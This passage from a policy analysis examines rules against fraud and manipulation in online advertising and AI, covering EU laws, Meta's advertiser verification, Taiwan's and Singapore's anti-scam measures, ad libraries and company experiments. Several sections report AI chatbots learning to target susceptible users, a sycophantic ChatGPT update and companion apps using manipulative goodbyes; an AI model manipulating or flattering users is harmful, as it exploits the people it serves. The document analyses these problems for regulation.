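Targeting is much easier to control than data supply because a handful of platforms deliver most personalized ads. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. It bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, which European law defines as data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other categories. It also bans them from showing ads based on profiling to anyone they are reasonably certain is a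 minor. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

In 2024, after civil-society organizations complained and the Commission asked questions, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, because group membership can reveal someone's politics or religion. The law worked as intended here, and a regulator could see the problem because LinkedIn offered group membership to advertisers as a targeting option.

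Delivery optimization has no such menu. Software that has learned to show an ad to people who click on similar ads may in effect select people with an illness, even though no database field records the illness. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals something sensitive counts as sensitive, so using a proxy doesn't necessarily avoid the ban. Proving that this selection occurred would require the platform's delivery records, and someone would first have to think to check them.

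The list of sensitive categories is also a poor match for fraud, because it comes from the history of discrimination. It doesn't include old age, a habit of answering sweepstakes letters (as Epsilon's "opportunity seekers" had), or being short of money (as the woman whose rent payment bounced is). An EU platform may therefore lawfully show an ad to people because they resemble those who fell for something similar, provided it has a legal basis for using the data and nothing else about the ad is illegal.

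The ban on profiling minors applies only when the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, and the act doesn't require platforms to collect more data to find out. A teenager who gave a false birth date can therefore get the same targeted ads as an adult.

The harm the EU's bans have prevented is hard to measure because they took effect for everyone in the Union at the same time, leaving no comparison group there like the Android users unaffected by Apple's change.

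### The end of political ads on Meta and Google in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect on October 10, 2025, goes further than the Digital Services Act. Companies may use personal data to target or deliver an online political ad only if they collected the data directly from the person and the person gave separate, explicit consent to its use for political ads. The regulation forbids profiling with sensitive data, even with consent. Ads must carry a label and a notice naming the sponsor, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy them in the three months before a vote. Because the regulation covers delivery as well as targeting, it also limits how the platform itself chooses an audience, which most rules on advertisers do not.

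Google and Meta chose to leave the market instead of complying. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, both citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of applying the rules. Meta's exit also covered ads on social issues. TikTok had refused political ads since 2019.

Campaigns without a large following of their own had the most to lose. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2021) found that a much broader set of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, especially in lower-level races. A first-time candidate for a town council has lost a cheap way to become known, while a party leader with a million followers can still reach them for free. Charities that campaign on subjects like migration or climate lost their ads too, although they don't seek votes.

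Voters may not have lost much information, since Allcott and colleagues' trial found no detectable effect from removing political ads. But for the same reason, the regulation probably did little to prevent manipulation by ads.

These rules hardly affected covert operators. The people running GoLaxy's fake personas and the accounts that Anthropic found were never going to declare a sponsor. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the press revealed that members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party were behind a Facebook page that had posted AI-made images of a rival, Frans Timmermans. The page reached people through ordinary posts rather than paid ads.

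A platform's ban also works only if the platform can detect the ads it forbids. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined political ads whose buyers had not declared them as political. Facebook missed 61% more of these ads worldwide than it detected, and 55% of the US ads it flagged were not political. If detection is still this inaccurate, an advertiser who lies has a fair chance of evading a ban, and some honest businesses lose nonpolitical ads.

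The political advertising regulation shows a risk in the test of control. So few companies deliver these ads that a rule could reach nearly all of them, but this also meant that two corporate decisions were enough to remove most paid political reach online from 27 countries, which lawmakers had not asked for.

### Systems that need no brokered data

Even if every law described here worked perfectly, Meta would still know what its own users watch and click. ChatGPT could still match an ad to the conversation on the screen, which arguably involves no profile of the user. A chatbot trained on user feedback could still learn to single out susceptible users, as one did in simulations by Williams and colleagues. The experiments also suggest that a personal profile adds less than a percentage point to a good message's effect. A political persuader who lost all brokered data would lose at most about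 a tenth of the effect.

The objection is right about persuasion through platforms and assistants, but it is much weaker for frauds that start outside them. A phone swindler needs numbers, an identity thief needs account details, and Epsilon's clients needed addresses. Such frauds can have thin margins, and the one in the earlier mailing example would have lost money without its modeled list. Bian and colleagues' results support this, since the frauds that declined were those that relied on data.

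The small gain from personalization also weakens the case against limits, at least in politics. If profiles make political messages only slightly more persuasive, honest campaigns lose little when a law forbids using them. The European regulation hurt campaigns because the platforms stopped selling political ads altogether. A narrower rule that left untargeted political ads easy to sell might have kept the platforms in the market.

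The limits may shift business to companies that have their own data, which means Meta, Google, Amazon and increasingly OpenAI. Advertisers who can't buy data elsewhere have more reason to spend with them. That would make the remaining stage easier to control, and it would give those companies more of the information that regulators had hoped to restrict.

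## Legal and company record: limits on ad access, testing and AI models

Fraudsters who cannot buy a list can still buy ads if a platform will open an account for them. Ad access does well on most of the four tests. A few companies sell nearly all personalized ads, and they can see each ad and each payment. No other platform would serve a fraudster as well as Facebook, but if he loses his account there, he can usually open another.

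### Why Meta resisted verifying everyone

A person can buy most ads on Meta with only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a birth date. Advertiser verification requires proof of identity before any ad runs, so a banned fraudster needs a new identity as well as a new phone number. Meta introduced verification for American political ads in 2018, after Russians posed as American activists and paid for some ads in rubles. In 2020 Google said it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it said it had verified more than 90%.

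A Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, reprinted in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025), explains why Meta did not follow. Staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. One vendor quoted at least $20 per advertiser. At that price, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate probably covers much more than checking documents. Meta could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks, but it chose a "reactive only" approach, verifying all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone, Meta's spokesman, denied that the company had tried to stall regulation and called verification "not a silver bullet".

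The documents partly support Stone on the last point. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares total amounts, removing every unverified advertiser would still leave a third of the problematic ads. In practice more would remain, because some fraudsters would borrow or rent an identity to pass verification.

### Taiwan

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, and its response did not satisfy regulators. In 2024 they demanded verification of all advertisers and told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to comply. Taiwan's fraud act also requires platforms to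 write a fraud prevention plan and publish a yearly transparency report, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners.

The reported results differ widely.

| What changed | Source of the figure | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads, immediately after mandatory verification | Meta's internal tests in Taiwan and other markets | Up to 29% |
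| Investment scam ads detected per week, 2024 peak to June 2026 | Taiwan's digital ministry | 77,484 to 388 (99%) |
| Impersonation ads detected per week, same period | Taiwan's digital ministry | 38,139 to 670 (98%) |
| Fake-investment cases and losses since August 2024 | Taiwanese police | More than 70% |

Meta's 29% figure is the best estimate of the effect of verification alone. *United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, compares the worst week of 2024 with an average week two years later, which exaggerates the fall. Its figures also include the effects of Taiwan's other measures. The ministry scans ads with its own AI system and runs a website where the public has reported more than 1.1 million suspected scams, about half of which officials confirmed. Fraudsters may also have learned which ads the scans catch.

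The police figures in mashdigi's *Meta removed 7.8 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* are more relevant because they count victims and money. But they cover only one kind of fraud, and bank and police measures could have contributed. The trend was also uneven. TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported in 2025 that fraud cases had fallen early in the year but that the value of successful scams surged from March to May. Opposition legislators complained in September 2026 that Taiwan had lost NT$164.3 billion (about US$5 billion) to fraud in two years and that nine in ten scam ads still came from Meta (三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*).

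The fines Taiwan has collected are small. Meta paid about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. In August 2026 the ministry fined it NT$10 million in one day, half of it over the disclosure of AI-made or deepfake images of people in ads, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of cases on time. The threat of a $180,000 fine per ad changed Meta's behavior when the company had paid almost nothing.

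### Where the blocked ads went

When Taiwan's rule blocked an unverified advertiser whose campaign also targeted other countries, Meta's software showed the same ads more often in those countries. According to a document from March 2025, "Revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries," and the same would happen with harm. If a fraudster spreads $10,000 evenly over five countries and one blocks him, he spends $2,500 instead of $2,000 in each of the other four, and Meta earns the same.

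The displacement is probably incomplete, because an ad in which a Taiwanese celebrity recommends a stock is useless in Brazil. The documents, as Reuters reported them, give no figure for the share of harm that moved. But Horwitz's test for Reuters shows how little the other countries had done to stop it. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Meta's system rejected his scam-like ads for Taiwan and Singapore but accepted them for the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil.

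If only a few countries adopted the same rule, it would therefore achieve less worldwide than it did in Taiwan. Each large market that adopts it leaves fewer places for the ads to go. Meta's staff warned that regulators in the countries the ads moved to would probably crack down too. Meta planned to announce voluntary verification of all advertisers in 2025, then canceled the announcement.

In August 2026, Meta introduced ad verification in Poland after a request for a €250 million fine (iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot*, 2026). Three months later, its policy director for Türkiye said that half of Meta's advertisers were verified and that the goal was 90% (Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor*, 2026). American campaigners want states to pass a model bill, the SAFE Platforms Act, and are asking for identity checks like those banks make.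 They argue that without a common standard, scammers move from one platform to another (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026).

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act in its handling of scam ads, and asked for stronger checks on who is behind the ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. Meta's worst-case estimate for universal verification was about $9.9 billion in the first year, so the EU can now threaten a comparable penalty, as Taiwan did.

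Verification takes honest advertisers time, and $20 is a noticeable expense for someone who spends $200. Regulators often want some of the advertiser's details made public, which could endanger a dissident or a shelter for abused women. Fraud-detection software also makes mistakes. In June 2026 Meta wrongly suspended accounts in Taiwan and restored nearly 90% of them after the government stepped in (Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026)). Those suspensions may have been unrelated to ad rules, but a business that depends on one platform has an interest in a quick appeal.

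### Singapore

Singapore has tried narrower orders as well as broad ones. In September 2025 its police ordered Meta to act against scams that impersonated a list of senior officials. Those scams fell, but scammers switched to impersonating people who were not on the list, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second order in January 2026 extended this protection to other officials and to anyone the police think scammers are likely to impersonate.

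The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026) goes much further. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have until January 31, 2027, to check every advertiser against government records before its first ad runs. They must also refuse financial ads from anyone without a license or a licensed firm's authorization. The code counts agencies, influencers and anyone who pays for an ad as advertisers, which should make it harder to hide behind a rented agency account, as fraudsters in China did.

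A license check can block some ads that an identity check would allow, because a real person with a real passport can still sell a fake investment. Google has required British financial advertisers to prove that the regulator has authorized them since 2021, and reports of ad scams declined afterwards, according to Search Engine Land's *Google financial services verification policies now rolled out in the UK*. The method works only for products that need a license, which miracle diets do not.

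Singapore's results so far come from its earlier, weaker rules. Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore tightens scam rules for social media, messaging and eCommerce platforms* reports that scam cases on the services covered by the rules fell by about 37% between 2024 and 2025. In the first half of 2026, cases on those services fell 14.1% from a year earlier, slightly less than the 14.4% fall in all scam cases. If the rules had been driving the decline, cases on the covered services should have fallen faster than the rest.

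The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) also describes a new trend of online ads that offer free investment tips in the name of a university or a brokerage. People who respond end up in WhatsApp groups with fake mentors. Investment scam cases fell by 16.2% but losses by only 5.1%, so the average loss per case rose from about S$66,000 to S$75,000. Cases on the marketplace Carousell rose by 17.1%. The police attribute much of the rise in shopping scams to a craze for Pokémon cards, which account for more than half of the extra cases, so the Carousell increase may not mean that scammers moved there from Facebook.

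### Making someone pay for the losses

A platform has little reason to search for fraud that others pay for. Suppose a suspected fraudster spends $1,000 on ads and would take $3,000 from victims if he is a fraud. If p is the probability that he is one, and the platform must repay a share λ of the losses, it does better by banning him when

p × λ × $3,000 > $1,000

With full liability, the platform should ban any advertiser who is more than 33% likely to be a fraudster. If it has to repay half the losses, the threshold rises to 67%. If it has to repay only a fifth, it profits even from an advertiser it knows is a fraudster, so a small share of liability may change nothing. But full liability also leads to more bans of honest businesses. Among advertisers right at the 33% threshold, the platform bans two honest businesses for every fraudster, far more than under Meta's 95% rule.

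An internal Meta analysis put the cost of liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain at up to $9.3 billion. The EU has chosen a milder form of liability. Under a deal on payment services reached in November 2025, banks and other payment firms must refund certain victims of impersonation. A platform is liable to those firms only if it was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Financial advertisers must also show the largest platforms that they are allowed to offer their services. A parliamentary committee approved the agreed text in May 2026 (Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026)).

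The condition that platforms be informed should make them answer reports, which Meta's staff found the company mostly failed to do in 2023. It doesn't address losses that occur before the first report arrives, and a fraudster who changes accounts every day may never need an ad to run past that first report.

Stopping fraud at the payment may work better than stopping it at the ad, because it also covers scams that begin with a phone call or a friend's hacked account. In 80.8% of Singapore's cases in early 2026, victims made the transfer themselves, so stronger passwords would not have helped. Victims lost S$410.6 million. Police and their partners persuaded victims not to send at least S$127.1 million, about 24% of what would otherwise have been lost, and froze S$97.7 million after it had been sent.

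Fraudsters can ask for cryptocurrency or cash instead of a bank transfer, but it is harder to get a frightened pensioner to pay this way. Cryptocurrency made up 16% of Singapore's losses, though the amount had fallen 43% in a year, and police report victims handing over cash and valuables in person. Payment checks also delay or refuse some legitimate payments, and they don't address political influence or chatbots that keep people talking.

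### Ad libraries and what regulators see in them

An ad library is a public, searchable database of the ads on a platform. It lets journalists and regulators look for scams without asking the company. Meta launched its library in 2018, and the Digital Services Act now requires every very large platform in the EU to have one.

Japanese regulators used Meta's library in this way in 2024, when Meta feared that Japan would order universal verification. According to the internal documents, Meta staff found the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

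Stone replied that deleting those ads also removes them from the platform, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. That is true of the deleted ads, but regulators can no longer use the search results to judge how common scams are in the rest of the system, because Meta had cleaned only the part they looked at. Taiwan's scans could have the same weakness.

A regulator could avoid the problem by sampling ads at random, weighted by views. Before its rules changed, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan broke a rule against false ads or banned products. A sample of 1,000 views would measure that share to within about 2.4 percentage points, and a second sample would reliably detect a 29% fall. Meta could not remove violating ads from such a sample in advance without removing them from the whole platform. The regulator would need the platform's delivery records, which a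 public ad library usually doesn't contain.

The EU has begun to enforce its rules on ad libraries, fining X €120 million in December 2025 for an inadequate library and other failings (PPC Land's *EU catches Meta letting under 13s slip through on Instagram and Facebook*).

### Experiments on users

The University of Zurich team that tested AI arguments on Reddit had to go to an ethics commission first, but a company that runs such a test on its own users generally doesn't. The main American rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that the federal government funds or conducts and to institutions that choose to follow them. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether showing them fewer positive or negative posts would change the users' mood. It published the results with Cornell researchers in 2014. Cornell's review board had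 decided that it did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it. The effects were tiny, but the experiment drew a large public reaction.

Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the best-known reform proposal, the DETOUR Act, in 2019 and revived it in later sessions, but Congress has never passed it. The bill would require online services with more than 100 million monthly users to get informed consent before sorting people into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments. These services would also have to set up independent review boards and tell users at least every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement or conversion.

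Testing is a weak chokepoint by two of the criteria. Outsiders cannot see the experiments, which number in the thousands at a large company. A company barred from running an experiment can instead release the new feature to everyone and compare results with the previous month's, which exposes more people and teaches the company less. The size limit also excludes most companion apps, where manipulative replies to users' goodbyes are common.

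The strongest objection to limiting experiments is that they also help people find harm. Without randomized tests, nobody would know that Facebook's delivery system makes ads look far more effective than they are, or that a manipulative goodbye makes people more likely to say they will quit an app. People also seem to judge experiments more harshly than adopting a policy without testing it. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that many people objected to an experiment comparing two policies even when they did not object to imposing either one on everyone.

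This is a good argument against requiring consent for every change of font, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure, because a company that finds harm can keep the result to itself. According to court filings that Reuters reported in 2025, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. It then ended the project. Meta said the method was flawed.

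Regulating what companies measure in their tests would probably do more good than regulating whether they can run them. ChatGPT's sycophantic update, for example, did well in A/B tests that measured whether users liked it. Regulators could require companies to record cancellations, complaints and refunds in tests above a certain size, and to keep the results for inspection. The Digital Services Act already lets regulators ask the largest platforms to explain how they test their algorithms.

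The EU can also act against product designs that come out of testing. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations on Instagram and Facebook broke the Digital Services Act (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). Its planned Digital Fairness Act would cover manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalization that exploits people's weaknesses, and could reach smaller companies that the Digital Services Act treats more lightly. Regulating designs doesn't require access to companies' experiments, but regulators have to recognize that a design is harmful, and by then millions of people have used it.

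### AI developers' rules and the models they don't control

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models for fraud or covert influence operations. They scan for misuse, close accounts and publish some of the cases. The companies adopted these rules voluntarily. *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes concern that election observers may not be able to rely on such measures after changes of leadership at technology companies.

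Companies also disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the dangers that could stop a release. OpenAI's first safety framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left the problem to its usage policies and misuse investigations. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess.

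Such a threshold is hard to define. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative tactics and persuasive effect don't reliably go together, so a company has to measure both. The obvious persuasion test checks whether a new model is more persuasive in conversation than the last one, which leaves out the audience that a platform can supply.

Researchers trained a small downloadable model to persuade at least as well as GPT-4o, so a competent harmful user loses little if OpenAI bans them. The license on Meta's Llama models prohibits fraud and disinformation, but Meta cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computers. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that fraudsters now use AI to mass-produce content and keep changing accounts.

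Monitoring still provides useful information, since it led OpenAI to the Chinese operation with hundreds of staff. Tight restrictions also burden honest users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them.

### Laws on manipulative AI

Open models matter much less when a company's own chatbot manipulates users, because a law that binds the company changes the product those users already talk to. The company can also replace a model more easily than it can replace angry users.

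The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

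The ban applies if distorting behavior is either the aim or the effect, so a company cannot avoid it by saying the distortion was unintended. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. The guidelines also give the example of software that targets ads for predatory loans at people in poor areas who are in financial trouble. The ban would protect the woman whose rent payment bounced from that ad, but not from the budgeting ad, because a monthly subscription is hardly a significant harm.

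That threshold excludes ordinary advertising from the ban, which the guidelines treat as lawful persuasion if it is open and respects people's choices. It also excludes most of the small harms that testing produces. Keeping someone on a chatbot for an extra forty seconds will rarely count as significant harm, even if it happens to ten million people.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules, with the three-hour reminder for minors, and lets injured users sue. An early version came closer to addressing the cause by restricting unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using the app, but legislators removed that part. Reminders are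 a weak remedy, since warnings did not stop chatbots from persuading people in Salvi's and Lin's experiments.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is narrower and better targeted, barring operators from choosing ads based on what a person tells the chatbot. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Because the law requires intent, it would be hard to apply to a system that learned the behavior from user ratings.

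### The stages compared

The table includes the data and targeting rules covered earlier.

| Stage | Who controls it | How easily harmful users can replace it | Best evidence of effect | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Hundreds of brokers; Apple for iPhone tracking | Easily, from another broker or a platform's own data | Up to 6.1% fewer fraud complaints per 10 points of iPhone share | Less effective ads; Meta expected to lose $10 billion |
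| Targeting | A few platforms | Fairly easily, because delivery software finds similar people | LinkedIn removed an option; no measured fall in harm | Small campaigns lose cheap reach |
| Ad access | A few platforms | Partly, through other countries, rented accounts and unpaid posts | Up to 29% fewer scam ads in Meta's tests | Identity checks, delays and wrongful bans |
| Payments | Banks and payment firms | Partly, through cryptocurrency and cash | About 24% of potential losses stopped in Singapore | Delayed or refused transfers |
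| Company experiments | Each company | Easily, by releasing features untested | None | Fewer tests that find and fix harm |
| AI models used by outsiders | A few developers for the best models; nobody for downloaded copies | Easily, with a downloadable model | Accounts closed; no measured fall in harm | Refusals and monitoring of private chats |
| A company's own chatbot | The company that runs it | Hard for the company, if the law covers its market | One of six companion apps avoided manipulative goodbyes; no measured effect of a law | Some features lost; higher prices if use falls |
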